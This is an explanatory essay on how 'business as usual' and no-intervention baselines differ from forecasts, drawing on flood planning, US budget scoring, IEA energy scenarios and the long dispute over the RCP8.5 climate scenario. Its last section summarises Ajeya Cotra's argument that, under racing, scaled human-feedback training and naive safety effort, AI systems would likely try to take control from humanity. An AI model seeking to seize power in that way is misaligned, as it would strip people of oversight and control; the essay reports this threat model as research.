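# Business-as-usual and no-intervention baselines in advanced AI scenarios

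## What a baseline is, and what "default" can mean

A baseline is the course of events against which someone compares a policy, plan or warning. A flood engineer needs one to estimate the value of a levee, and a budget office needs one to estimate the cost of a tax cut. People who write about advanced AI need one too, but they usually call it the "default", the "status quo", "business as usual" or the "current trajectory". They often argue that somebody must act soon to depart from it. The strength of that argument depends on what the default includes, especially whether it includes people who see the danger coming and try to stop it.

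Take the sentence "On the current trajectory, AI will cause a catastrophe." A speaker could mean any of these:

- If nobody takes special action against the danger, AI will cause a catastrophe.
- If the laws and commitments now in force stay as they are, and nobody adds to them, AI will cause a catastrophe.
- If one group, say AI safety researchers, does no more than it does now while everyone else behaves as expected, AI will cause a catastrophe.
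- Even counting everything people will probably do about it, a catastrophe is the most likely outcome.

Only the last is a plain prediction, and it needs the most evidence. The first is mostly a claim about technology, specifically how capable the systems become and whether their makers can control them. The last also requires a forecast of politics. Someone can accept the first and reject the last without contradiction, just as a doctor can believe that an infection would kill a patient if left untreated and still expect the patient to recover with treatment.

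### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A scenario is a story about how events could go, with enough causal detail that a reader can follow how each step leads to the next. It doesn't need a probability. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, and people can later check it against events. A conditional forecast is a statement of what will happen if a named condition holds, and it leaves open how likely that condition is. "If nobody raises the levee, the river will flood Main Street by 2050" is a conditional forecast. If the town raises the levee, the forecast has not failed, but nobody will be able to find out whether it was right.

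Even professional planners group the most likely future with the future that would follow from a specified event. The Institute for Water Resources' *Guide to Constructing the Without Project Scenario (Condition)* (2012), a manual for river and flood planners in the US Army Corps of Engineers, borrows a scheme that sorts scenarios by whether they address what will happen, what can happen, or how someone could reach a chosen target. The scheme puts both kinds of future under "what will happen". Ordinary English makes them even easier to confuse, because a writer can drop the if-clause and keep the "will".

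### One town, four baselines

The same manual describes Elliott City, a hypothetical historic town on the US East Coast. Its shops and taverns provide about 500 jobs, and its river caused major floods seven times in the last century. In one version, the government has authorised a reservoir upstream, but money is short and a conservation group objects. A citizens' group wants the county, which is rich, to manage the watershed itself.

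The following details are invented. The county has already paid for a floodwall, it will probably give the citizens' group its watershed programme, and the Corps will probably build the reservoir eventually. The damage figures in the table are also invented.

| Baseline | What it includes in Elliott City | Flood damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| No-intervention baseline: nobody takes special action against the problem, whether or not that is likely | No floodwall, no watershed programme, no reservoir | $10 million |
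| Current-policies baseline: the laws and commitments in force on a stated date, and no new ones | The floodwall | $7 million |
| No-additional-effort baseline: one group (here the Corps) does no more than now while everyone else behaves as expected | The floodwall and the watershed programme | $5 million |
| Expected course: what the author thinks will most likely happen, with all likely responses counted | The floodwall, the watershed programme and the reservoir | $2 million |

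An official who wants to know what the reservoir is worth can compare the finished town with each baseline and get $8 million, $5 million, $3 million or zero a year. The right answer is $3 million. The two higher figures include the benefits of work that the county did or was going to do, and the zero comes from including the reservoir in the baseline as well as in the finished town. Each of the other baselines is right for a different question.

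A no-intervention baseline helps researchers measure the size of a problem and judge whether acting against it is worthwhile. *Coastal flood damage and adaptation costs under 21st century sea-level rise* estimates that if nobody adapts, between 0.2% and 4.6% of the world's population will face flooding each year by 2100, with annual losses of 0.3% to 9.3% of world output. Its abstract adds that damages on this scale are "very unlikely to be tolerated by society" and that adaptation will be widespread. These statements are consistent because the projected damage is the reason to expect people to build dikes, which would cost $12 billion to $71 billion a year in 2100, far less than the damage they would avert.

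Readers can mistake the figure for doing nothing for a prediction. *Economic motivation for raising coastal flood defenses in Europe* estimates that, under heavy fossil fuel use, coastal floods would cause €24 billion of damage a year in the European Union in 2100 if governments built defences wherever they pay for themselves. If governments did nothing, the yearly damage would be about €1.24 trillion higher. A headline saying that coastal floods "will" cost Europe over a trillion euros a year would overstate the damage about fiftyfold if governments built those defences. Neither figure is a forecast. Governments may well build less than the economic optimum, so the expected damage probably lies somewhere between the two.

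### Current law and current policy

Budget forecasters have long used current-policies baselines. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress nonpartisan estimates, projects spending and revenue on the assumption that existing laws generally stay in place, and uses the result as a benchmark for proposed bills. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the agency does not try to predict how Congress might amend the law. Its projections reflect the law as of a particular date. In its outlook for the coming decade, CBO (2026) counted laws in place on January 14, 2026, and projected that federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP to 120% in 2036.

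When legislators change the law, the benchmark changes too. CBO estimates that the 2025 tax and spending act added $4.7 trillion to the deficits it had projected a year earlier, while higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion. It would be odd to call the earlier projection a mistake because of these changes, but a bondholder who took it as a prediction of what Congress would do would have misread it.

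Brookings' *What are budget baselines* explains that even "no change" can have two meanings. A current-law baseline assumes that temporary provisions expire on schedule, while a current-policy baseline assumes that lawmakers extend them. In 2025, large parts of the 2017 tax cuts were about to lapse. Extending them would add $4 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034 measured against current law, but nothing measured against current policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that using the current-policy baseline was like renewing a lease and expecting to pay no rent because it is only an extension.

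The Senate's budget chairman adopted the current-policy view anyway, and the agency ended up costing the same tax title both ways. In CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter to a senator, the title raises deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion over ten years against the agency's own baseline, and lowers them by $0.3 trillion against the one the chairman had adjusted. The bill was the same bill. (The names invite confusion: what budget experts call "current law" is the closer match to a current-policies baseline as defined above, since extending an expiring provision takes a new law.)

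Energy modellers face the same choice. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) Current Policies Scenario includes only policies firmly in place in August 2026 and assumes that time-limited policies expire without further action. Its Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and official strategies, and extends the time-limited policies. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) warns readers not to regard any of its scenarios as a forecast.

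The word "trajectory" is also ambiguous because it can mean that current rules stay fixed or that current trends continue. An earlier commentary, IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), illustrates the difference. Where people are already installing new technology at scale, business as usual would mean that the change continues and perhaps speeds up, so the Current Policies Scenario is not necessarily business as usual, though it might look like it. The trends may also include a trend in the rules. If legislatures have passed more laws on a subject every year for a decade, it would be strange to call a trajectory on which they suddenly stop "current".

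### When one group asks what its own work adds

The no-additional-effort baseline suits anyone deciding whether to put in more work. The Corps of Engineers uses a very similar one. In *Planning Fundamentals Refresh*, Skaggs and Savage (2023) tell the Corps's planners to forecast conditions without the federal action under study, but to include whatever other public and private bodies can be expected to do.

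This means guessing at other people's behaviour. Planners on the Meramec River in Missouri wanted to restore mussel habitat damaged by old lead mines, but did not know how thoroughly the US Environmental Protection Agency would clean up the mine waste. So they ran their habitat model with a high and a low level of clean-up. Skaggs and Savage report that the size of the benefit changed but the list of cost-effective plans did not. In a less lucky case, the other party's response might decide whether the work is worth doing at all, and the planners would then need a proper estimate of it.

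For an AI safety researcher choosing a project, the corresponding baseline is a world in which governments, companies and the public act as they probably would, but the researcher's own field makes no further progress. This baseline is a poor guide to how worried everybody should be, because it leaves out safety researchers' help but includes everyone else's.

An insurer in Elliott City, or a family deciding whether to buy a house there, wants to know the expected course. It is the hardest of the four to estimate because it depends on both engineering and politics. It can also mislead the people whose actions it includes. If a Corps official sees $2 million a year and concludes that the town no longer needs a reservoir, the figure becomes wrong, because it took into account what the Corps was likely to do.

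### Scenarios kept free of policy

Analysts also build a fifth kind of baseline, which resembles the no-intervention baseline but has a different purpose. They remove policy from the model, sometimes including existing policy, so that they can add measures back one at a time and see the effect of each. In Elliott City, this could mean leaving out the county's rules against building on low ground, which nobody proposes to repeal, to find out how much damage they prevent. A no-intervention baseline starts from the present and assumes nobody takes new action, whereas a policy-free baseline may describe a town that has never existed. It is still useful for comparison, like the placebo group in a drug trial.

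Climate researchers have used both. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) describe baseline scenarios as worlds with no additional effort against climate change or, in some cases, worlds with no climate policy after some earlier date. (RCP8.5 is a baseline with very high emissions that many people took for business as usual.) They also point out that nobody can know exactly what a world without climate policy would have looked like. Modellers can only estimate it, so any claim about how much policy has achieved is uncertain too.

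Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2020), in *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis*, match each kind of scenario to a use. They find a policy-free baseline essential for judging what existing policies have done. The United Nations Environment Programme used one to calculate that the policies in force in 2019 would cut emissions in 2030 by only about four billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They call the same baseline inappropriate for a government working out how to meet a target already in law, because it measures cost from "an already non-existent world". This makes further cuts look more expensive than they are and may discourage governments from making them.

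They would drop the phrase "business as usual" because, they argue, every future now involves large disruption, whether from climate policy or from the climate itself. Their complaint about loose terms is fair. A glossary from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, defines baseline scenarios as having no policies beyond those already in force, legislated or planned, but notes that people use the term interchangeably with "no policy scenario". The two can differ widely, so a reader who meets either label has to check which policies the modellers included.

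### From a conditional forecast to an overall one

A conditional forecast and an overall forecast can differ widely without any disagreement between the people who make them. The law of total probability connects the two:

P(harm) = P(no response) × P(harm if no response) + P(response) × P(harm if response)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 60% if nobody responds to the danger and 20% if people do, and suppose the odds of a response are even. Then

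P(harm) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

The overall chance is 40%. One person might quote the 60%, another the 20% and a third the 40%, and all three could hold the same view of the world. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on forecasting, suggests that some of the wide spread in estimates of AI risk exists because people assume different amounts of safety spending and regulation without saying so. The essay offers no data for this, and the rest of the spread may well be real disagreement about the technology. Asking each forecaster for both conditional probabilities would be an easy way to test the suggestion.

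The formula also separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether anyone will respond and whether the response will be enough. Evidence that governments will act answers only the first. If the chance of a response rises from 50% to 90%, the overall risk falls from 40% to 24%. But if the response is so feeble that the chance of catastrophe is 50% even with it, the overall risk is 51% despite the 90% chance of a response, which is higher than the original 40%.

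A voluntary code of conduct and a worldwide halt to training would both count as responses, so a careful forecaster would give each level of response its own term. An estimate of what happens if governments respond also doesn't necessarily show what the response causes. Fires that draw ten engines destroy more houses than fires that draw one, because larger fires draw more engines. Governments may likewise respond hardest in the futures where AI has already proved dangerous. In that case the gap between the 60% and the 20% would not measure how much good a response does. To measure that, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ only in the response.

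Forecasting is harder when the forecast itself changes what people do. The essay's main point is that a loud warning of disaster can prompt the measures that prevent it, while a soothing forecast can make disaster more likely. It recommends publishing two conditional estimates, one assuming no response and one assuming a response, because people's reactions don't make either one wrong. It links the problem to what Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the habit of underestimating how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can foresee.

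A reader corrects the essay in a comment, noting that an overall forecast can usually take account of its own effect. Suppose the risk is again 60% without a response and 20% with one, both invented figures, and the chance of a response equals whatever risk the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 60%, the true risk is 36%. If the forecaster announces 20%, it is 52%. If the forecaster announces about 43%, the true risk is also about 43%. Such a self-consistent number always exists if the true risk changes without sudden jumps as the announced risk changes. So even influential people can forecast the expected course, but they would have to know how the public reacts to them, and few do.

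The same reader thinks many predictions with no stated condition are best read as predictions about the "default trajectory". That reading is charitable and often correct, but it doesn't identify which default the forecaster had in mind.

### Four responses to look for

Four responses matter most when checking what a scenario of advanced AI leaves out. Regulation covers laws, licences, liability rules and treaties. Public backlash is action by voters, customers and workers who turn against a technology, including boycotts, strikes and voting out a government. Reactions to incidents are what anyone does after an accident or attack has made the danger visible. Laboratory restraint is an AI developer's own decision to delay, limit or stop training or releasing a model.

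For each of the four, a reader can ask whether the scenario includes it and, if so, whether it changes the outcome. If parliaments pass weak laws too late, the writer has taken a view on whether the response will be enough, and a critic can dispute it. When parliaments don't appear at all, the writer may have left them out on purpose or may never have thought about them. A response also doesn't always help, since strict rules in one country could push development into another with none.

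The four can also trigger one another. An accident can start a backlash, the backlash can produce a law, and a company that expects the law may hold back a model before it has to. This makes reactions to incidents the easiest of the four to overlook. Grant and colleagues criticise a climate scenario in which 5°C of warming does the economy no harm. An AI scenario has the same fault if disasters accumulate and nobody changes course, unless the author explains why.

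A current-policies baseline almost inevitably misses such reactions, because laws take time to pass. After conflict in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies in 2026, the IEA found that its Current Policies Scenario could include few of the policy responses. Even its broader Stated Policies Scenario could include only measures that governments had already worked out. The agency therefore used speeches and other public statements to build an additional case, which explored what would happen if governments adopted and carried out the policies they had hinted at.

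## How a high-emissions climate scenario came to be called business as usual

Climate science has a well-recorded case of readers mistaking a no-intervention baseline for a forecast. In 2011 a group of energy modellers published RCP8.5, a scenario in which the world makes no effort to limit climate change and greenhouse gas emissions triple by 2100. Those emissions are very high for a no-intervention baseline. Within a few years hundreds of papers were calling the scenario business as usual, and many readers took that to mean it was the future they should expect. People argued over the label for more than a decade, and the president of the United States joined the argument in May 2026.

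### What the modellers built it for

A climate model calculates how the atmosphere and oceans react to greenhouse gases, but researchers have to specify how much gas people will emit. The models need so much computing power that research groups can run only a handful of emissions scenarios.

*The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) describes the hurried development of the set of scenarios that included RCP8.5. The IPCC had a report due in 2013, and climate modellers needed new inputs by 2010. Energy researchers therefore picked four "representative concentration pathways" far enough apart to produce clearly different climates, and left the matching stories about population, growth and technology for later. The number in each name is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other pollutants would trap at the end of the century.

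Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) say in *RCP 8.5* that the scenario's main purpose is to provide input for that round of climate model runs. A very high-emissions scenario is useful for this because the more a simulated planet warms, the easier it is to tell the effect of greenhouse gases from natural variation.

To get emissions that high, the modellers combined several unfavourable assumptions. Population reaches 12 billion in 2100. Incomes grow slowly, and the energy needed per dollar of output falls by only 0.5% a year, about half the rate from 1940 to 2000. Low-carbon technologies improve slowly. Energy demand almost triples over the century, and coal use rises almost tenfold.

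Detlef van Vuuren, lead author of the paper that introduced all four pathways, later told Hausfather that RCP8.5 was a possible world without climate policy but not the most likely one. Many combinations of population, growth and technology lead to middling emissions. Emissions reach the top of the range only if several things go wrong together. RCP8.5 was at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. This is its rank among published model runs, not a one-in-ten chance of it happening, because the runs were not a random sample of possible futures.

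In RCP8.5, "no policy" was shorthand for "no climate policy". The scenario still assumes that people notice smog and make their governments deal with it. Riahi and colleagues included the clean-air laws that governments had already passed or planned up to 2030. After that, they assumed that each region would tighten its rules once income passed $5,000 a head. By 2100 power stations emit almost no sulphur dioxide, but their carbon dioxide emissions remain very high. The modellers treated air pollution and climate change differently because many countries already had air-quality laws and few had serious climate laws.

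### How the label stuck

The paper by Riahi and colleagues calls RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case" and, in its conclusions, a "high-emission business as usual scenario". Both times they were comparing it with the other published scenarios. Riahi told Hausfather in 2019, "I wished I would have been clearer with what I meant". Careless readers dropped the adjectives and treated one high case among many as the standard one.

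Researchers could hardly avoid treating RCP8.5 as business as usual, because it was the only one of the four scenarios that included no climate policy. Van Vuuren's team had written that RCP6.0 could serve as a medium baseline, but the model run behind it included climate policy. A biologist who wanted to know what would happen to a species if the world did nothing had one obvious scenario to pick. The socioeconomic scenarios that would have provided more no-policy baselines were not published until 2017, about five years late.

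Studies of climate impacts then used the label in different senses. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 paper on coral reefs, calls RCP8.5 the "business-as-usual" scenario and correctly explains that it assumes no future efforts to cut emissions. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a 2021 study of South Korea, describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current carbon dioxide emissions continue. This description suggests that emissions stay level, but under RCP8.5 they triple.

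The Korean study then compares damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5 to predict what policy would achieve. The researchers who planned the pathways had warned in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three, because each pathway came with its own assumptions about society and technology. Some of the gap therefore comes from differences in things like population growth, and a government that treats the whole gap as the benefit of climate policy will overestimate that benefit.

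Hausfather found the same usage in the media and blamed it on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

### The 2020 dispute

In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, two climate researchers, argued in the journal *Nature* that the label "business as usual" was misleading. Their commentary started an exchange of four papers. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian group that advises planners, summarised the exchange.

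Hausfather and Peters looked mainly at where the energy system was heading. Coal use seemed to have peaked, yet RCP8.5 assumed that emissions from coal would grow fivefold by 2100. They judged that the policies then in force would lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with about 5°C in RCP8.5. For the years up to 2040, they preferred the IEA's projections, which start from countries' actual policies and targets. They worried that people who mistook the worst case for the likely one would give up or overestimate the cost of acting. They also wanted scenario makers to attach at least rough likelihoods to their scenarios, because users would otherwise make their own guesses.

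Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that summer in *PNAS*. They added up all the carbon dioxide that people had emitted since 2005 and found that RCP8.5 was within 1% of the total. They then extended the count using the IEA's current-policies and stated-policies projections, adding emissions from industry and from land use, such as forest clearance. RCP8.5 was the closest match to both totals in 2030. By 2050 the totals fell between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. Schwalm and his colleagues thought it prudent to plan with RCP8.5 because the IEA's figures leave out carbon that warming may release from soils and permafrost. They argued that a scenario is a planning tool and that nobody can call it misleading based on emissions that haven't happened yet.

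In a second exchange in November, Hausfather and Peters recalculated the cumulative totals and found both IEA projections closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 than to RCP8.5, in 2030 and in 2050. They said the earlier match relied on very uncertain land-use figures and on an assumption that land-use emissions would rise, although they fall in every standard scenario. Schwalm and colleagues replied that forecasters had repeatedly predicted a peak in land-use emissions that had not arrived. They added that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is what matters for the climate, and that RCP8.5 matched that amount best.

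The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schwalm and colleagues asked which curve fits total emissions so far and for the next few decades. Calling a scenario "business as usual" also makes a claim about 2100, and a scenario can track the running total well for its first 15 years and still be far off at the end of the century. In an invented example, two worlds each start out emitting 40 billion tonnes a year. Emissions stay flat in the first and grow by 1.5% a year in the second. After 15 years, the second world emits 25% more each year than the first, but its running total is only about an eighth higher. After 90 years, it emits almost four times as much each year.

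The dispute over land use matters for the same reason. If extra carbon from forests makes up for a shortfall from coal, total emissions can match RCP8.5 even though the energy system is very different from the one in the scenario. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whatever its source, as Schwalm and colleagues point out, but most of RCP8.5's growth in emissions comes from fossil fuels, so a match that depends on forests gives little reason to expect the rest of the scenario to come true.

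The Consortium thought both sides had a point. It suggested calling RCP8.5 a high-emissions scenario, and saw no harm in using it for planning up to mid-century, because the scenarios produce similar climates until then. That reason would justify using RCP4.5 just as well. The Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schwalm and Duffy worked, made a bolder claim to the press. Its release, *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, presented RCP8.5 as the closest approximation of what current climate policies would lead to.

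The participants in the exchange had no agreed probability to rely on, and the available estimates varied enough to support either side. Schwalm and colleagues cited a 2018 study, co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus, that gave a 35% chance of emissions exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century. Hausfather had reported a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance if there were no climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, published in 2024, used projections in which the chance of exceeding the emissions of RCP8.5's successor in 2100 is well below 1%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 5% is conditional on there being no climate policy and the 2018 study was about uncertainty in long-run economic growth.

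### Was it only a matter of wording?

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, doubted that the commentary in *Nature* changed much. In a 2020 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Schmidt proposed grading critiques by how much editing they would require, from one star for changing a sentence or two to four stars for rewriting every paper from scratch. If the only result was that people stopped saying "business as usual", Schmidt was content with that but found it "just not very substantive".

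Schmidt's verdict seems right for much of climate science. A paper on how the atmosphere behaves when greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre needs at most one sentence changed, because its result does not depend on how likely that amount is. Very high cases are also worth studying because emissions somewhat below RCP8.5's could produce the same climate. When researchers ran RCP8.5's emissions through models that simulate the carbon cycle, the resulting carbon dioxide concentration averaged 44 parts per million more than the standard pathway prescribes.

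The choice of baseline matters more in studies that estimate the value of a policy or tell people what to expect. In the South Korean comparison, that choice produces the result, so the calculation would have to be redone with a different baseline. That would earn two or three stars on Schmidt's scale.

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science noted that researchers considered the likelihood of scenarios like RCP8.5 low, given recent developments in the energy sector. The following year, the IPCC's *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with Long-term Goals*, a chapter of its report on cutting emissions, advised readers not to treat RCP8.5 or its successor as a typical business-as-usual projection. It described them as useful only as high-end, high-risk scenarios, which had become much less likely but could not be ruled out.

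### The 2026 retirement

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) sets out seven scenarios for the next round of climate models, which will inform the next IPCC report. Its 44 authors include Riahi, the lead author of the RCP8.5 paper. They write that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, which had replaced RCP8.5 at the top of the range, "have become implausible". Their reasons are the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions, and they cite Hausfather and Peters's 2020 commentary.

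They use "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible likelihood. They call this a subjective judgement and give no probabilities for any scenario, because the available methods require choices that researchers disagree about. Hausfather and Peters had asked for rough likelihoods.

The final emissions figures came out in September. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares old and new scenarios by running them through the same simple climate model.

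| Scenario | Climate policy | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | None | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | None | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High (new) | Governments roll back existing policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new) | Policies frozen as of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |

The highest scenario in each of the previous three generations led to warming of between 4.6°C and 4.9°C. The highest new scenario leads to over a degree less warming and has about half the emissions of SSP5-8.5.

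In the new High scenario, as van Vuuren and colleagues describe it, governments weaken or abandon their climate policies, cooperation between countries breaks down, and the cost of clean technology falls more slowly. They suggest this might happen if residents fight new wind farms, voters fear for jobs in fossil fuel industries, or the minerals for batteries and solar panels run short. The scenario explores a deep departure from current trends, and they state that it is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

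In 2011, modellers could produce a scenario without climate policy by assuming that governments would carry on much as before. By 2026, governments had passed so many climate laws that such a scenario would require repealing them. The no-intervention baseline no longer represented inaction, and the designers dropped it from the set of scenarios.

None of the seven scenarios is an expected course either. The Medium scenario is a current-policies baseline, which includes only policies that governments are carrying out and omits pledges and net-zero targets that no law backs. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it should not be considered the most likely scenario. The warning is needed because a scenario called "Medium", halfway up a chart, looks like a best guess. Hausfather thinks governments will probably go on strengthening their policies, as they have for two decades.

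The designers also asked modellers to leave out the damage that climate change does to farms, economies and ecosystems, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. The energy models also can't represent most of it properly. The High scenario is therefore judged plausible only on the assumption that more than 3°C of warming does no such damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that this omission matters most for the highest scenarios. Leaving out the damage also removes a reason for people to cut emissions. Two of the other scenarios include a response to the damage as an assumption. In one, emissions stay high until mid-century and then fall steeply, perhaps because people have seen the effects of warming. In the other, political obstacles weaken as the damage grows.

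### Trump's post and the critics

In May 2026 Donald Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Hausfather and colleagues replied within days that the new High scenario explores "a more Trumpian future". They found it ironic that Trump was criticising high-emissions scenarios while his administration was rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to stay open.

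The post got both the source and the claim wrong. Researchers under the World Climate Research Programme, which is separate from the IPCC, wrote the design paper, and they said the emissions had become implausible. RCP8.5 also depended on a condition that did not hold, so events had not refuted it. But people who had read for years that the world was heading towards RCP8.5 had some excuse for thinking a prediction had failed.

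Roger Pielke Jr., a more careful critic who has long objected to the use of RCP8.5, points out in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that many of the people behind the new scenarios have been central to scenario design for two decades or more. It is fair to worry about such a small group having so much influence over thousands of later papers. Members of the group wrote "business as usual" into the 2011 paper, but they also said that year that RCP8.5 was a very high case.

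*How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?*, a 2026 essay, accepts that dropping RCP8.5 is how science ought to work but says scientists took too long to do it. It accuses some of them of "revisionist history" for presenting climate policy as the main reason the scenario is now implausible.

### Averted, or never likely?

That accusation raises a problem for judging a baseline in hindsight. Climate policy and cheap renewables may have kept emissions below RCP8.5, or the world may never have been heading there.

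Emissions data alone cannot settle this, because they describe only the world in which governments passed climate laws and subsidised solar panels. Researchers can only estimate what would have happened without those efforts. Suppose that today's policies will lead to 2.9°C of warming. Someone who thinks the world was once on course for 4.7°C will credit the efforts with preventing 1.8°C, while someone who thinks it was on course for 3.5°C will credit them with preventing 0.6°C. A third person may think the world was always heading for 2.9°C and that the efforts achieved nothing. All three views are consistent with the same emissions record.

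The 2020 argument about whether emissions were tracking the scenario had the same weakness. Actual emissions already include the effects of existing policies, so we can learn little about what a world without policy would have emitted by checking whether they match a no-policy scenario.

Forecasts made before the outcome was known are more useful, because nobody could adjust them to fit it. Hausfather and colleagues averaged the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's database and got about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the IEA had estimated 3.5°C and Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors national policies, had estimated 3.6°C. Using the 3.5°C average as their baseline, Hausfather and colleagues attribute about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario to progress in policy and technology. The remaining 1°C is the difference between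 RCP8.5, a worst case, and the average no-policy scenario, so avoiding it required no action.

These figures are rough, because the average of published scenarios is not an estimate of the most likely future, just as a 90th percentile among them is not a one-in-ten chance. The IPCC's database also dates from 2022, and many of its scenarios already assume some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011. Hausfather and colleagues note that the database therefore probably understates the warming expected in 2011 without climate policy, in which case progress accounts for more than 0.7°C of the fall in projected warming. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under existing policies has dropped from 3.6°C to 2.6°C since 2015.

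A physical limit would be even better evidence, because it holds whatever governments do. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world has enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, in which people eventually turn coal into fuel for cars. If it doesn't, policy is not what averted the scenario. Riahi and colleagues had acknowledged that their scenario relied on much more oil and gas than the reserves companies could then extract, though no more than the upper estimates of what is in the ground.

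Even a perfect estimate of the no-policy world would not settle how much of the improvement to credit to policy. Solar power got cheap partly because the US government paid for research in the 1970s, Germany and Japan subsidised panels in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested heavily in manufacturing them. Policy gets most of the credit if all of this counts as climate policy, but little if only carbon taxes and the Paris Agreement do. The quarrel over revisionist history is partly about what counts as climate policy. Hausfather and colleagues concede that costs would probably have kept falling without the Paris Agreement.

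The claim that RCP8.5 was never likely is also compatible with the claim that it was averted. Van Vuuren said in 2019 that RCP8.5 had never been the most likely outcome without climate policy, and that it had become less likely since its publication. Similarly, smoke alarms make deadly fires rarer in a town, even though most of its houses would never have burned down.

Whichever account is right, governments and companies did respond to climate change, but the end of RCP8.5 doesn't show whether they have done enough. Hausfather's central estimate of warming by 2100, with policies frozen as of 2025, is 2.9°C, with a likely range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C. The IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the energy modellers' consortium, adds that even with the lower ceiling on emissions, warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate is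 very sensitive to greenhouse gases.

### What carries over to other baselines

"If nobody acts" can describe many different futures. The no-policy scenarios published alongside RCP8.5 were based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, and they ranged so widely that the lowest had emissions similar to RCP4.5. The same must be true of AI, where people disagree about how fast the systems will improve and how hard they will be to control. Readers of a scenario without AI safeguards need to know whether it lies near the middle or the top of the range.

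Users will also use whatever scenarios they are given. Thousands of researchers needed a no-policy scenario, the set contained only one, and its data circulated without the original warnings that it was a high case. Including a mid-range no-policy scenario as well would probably have prevented more mistakes than any footnote.

Baselines also go out of date. When RCP8.5 came out, global emissions had grown 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive, so continued growth in fossil fuel use seemed plausible. The next set of scenarios used data that stopped in 2015, and by the time the IPCC reported in 2021, the first several years they projected had already passed. AI changes faster than energy systems, so an AI baseline that leaves out a year of new models and laws may no longer describe current conditions.

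The hindsight problem is easier to reduce in advance than to solve afterwards. If people who publish a warning also record a dated range of what they expect without a response, later readers can at least check whether the danger was shrinking before anyone acted. They can also compare the outcome with that range instead of with the worst case. Climate researchers had to reconstruct such a range years later from a database that other people had built for other purposes.

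## AI scenarios that leave out responses on purpose

RCP8.5 leaves out climate policy by design, and much of the confusion about it began when people repeated its results without mentioning the omission. Several writers on advanced AI have tried to avoid this problem by listing what they omit and explaining why. Their conclusions mostly stay within the limits they set, but their wording sometimes goes further, and even a careful reader could miss a few of the omissions.

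### Cotra's three assumptions

An early example dates from 2022, when Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argues that AI systems will more likely than not take control from humanity if three assumptions hold. (Transformative AI means AI that speeds up science and technology enough to bring about a very different world.)

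- **Racing forward.** AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and they don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- **Training by human feedback scales far.** Companies train a large model on many kinds of task and reward it according to human judgements and other measures of performance. By making the model bigger and the tasks harder, they eventually get AI that can do scientific research by itself.
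- **Naive safety effort.** Companies work hard on everyday safety, such as stopping a model from insulting users, but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra finds the second assumption plausible, without defending it further, and adopts the other two "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. Conversations about AI takeover kept turning to whether people would heed warning signs, or would build such powerful systems at all. Fixing those answers in advance leaves the mostly technical question of whether training AI this way, with ordinary precautions, would produce systems that try to seize power.

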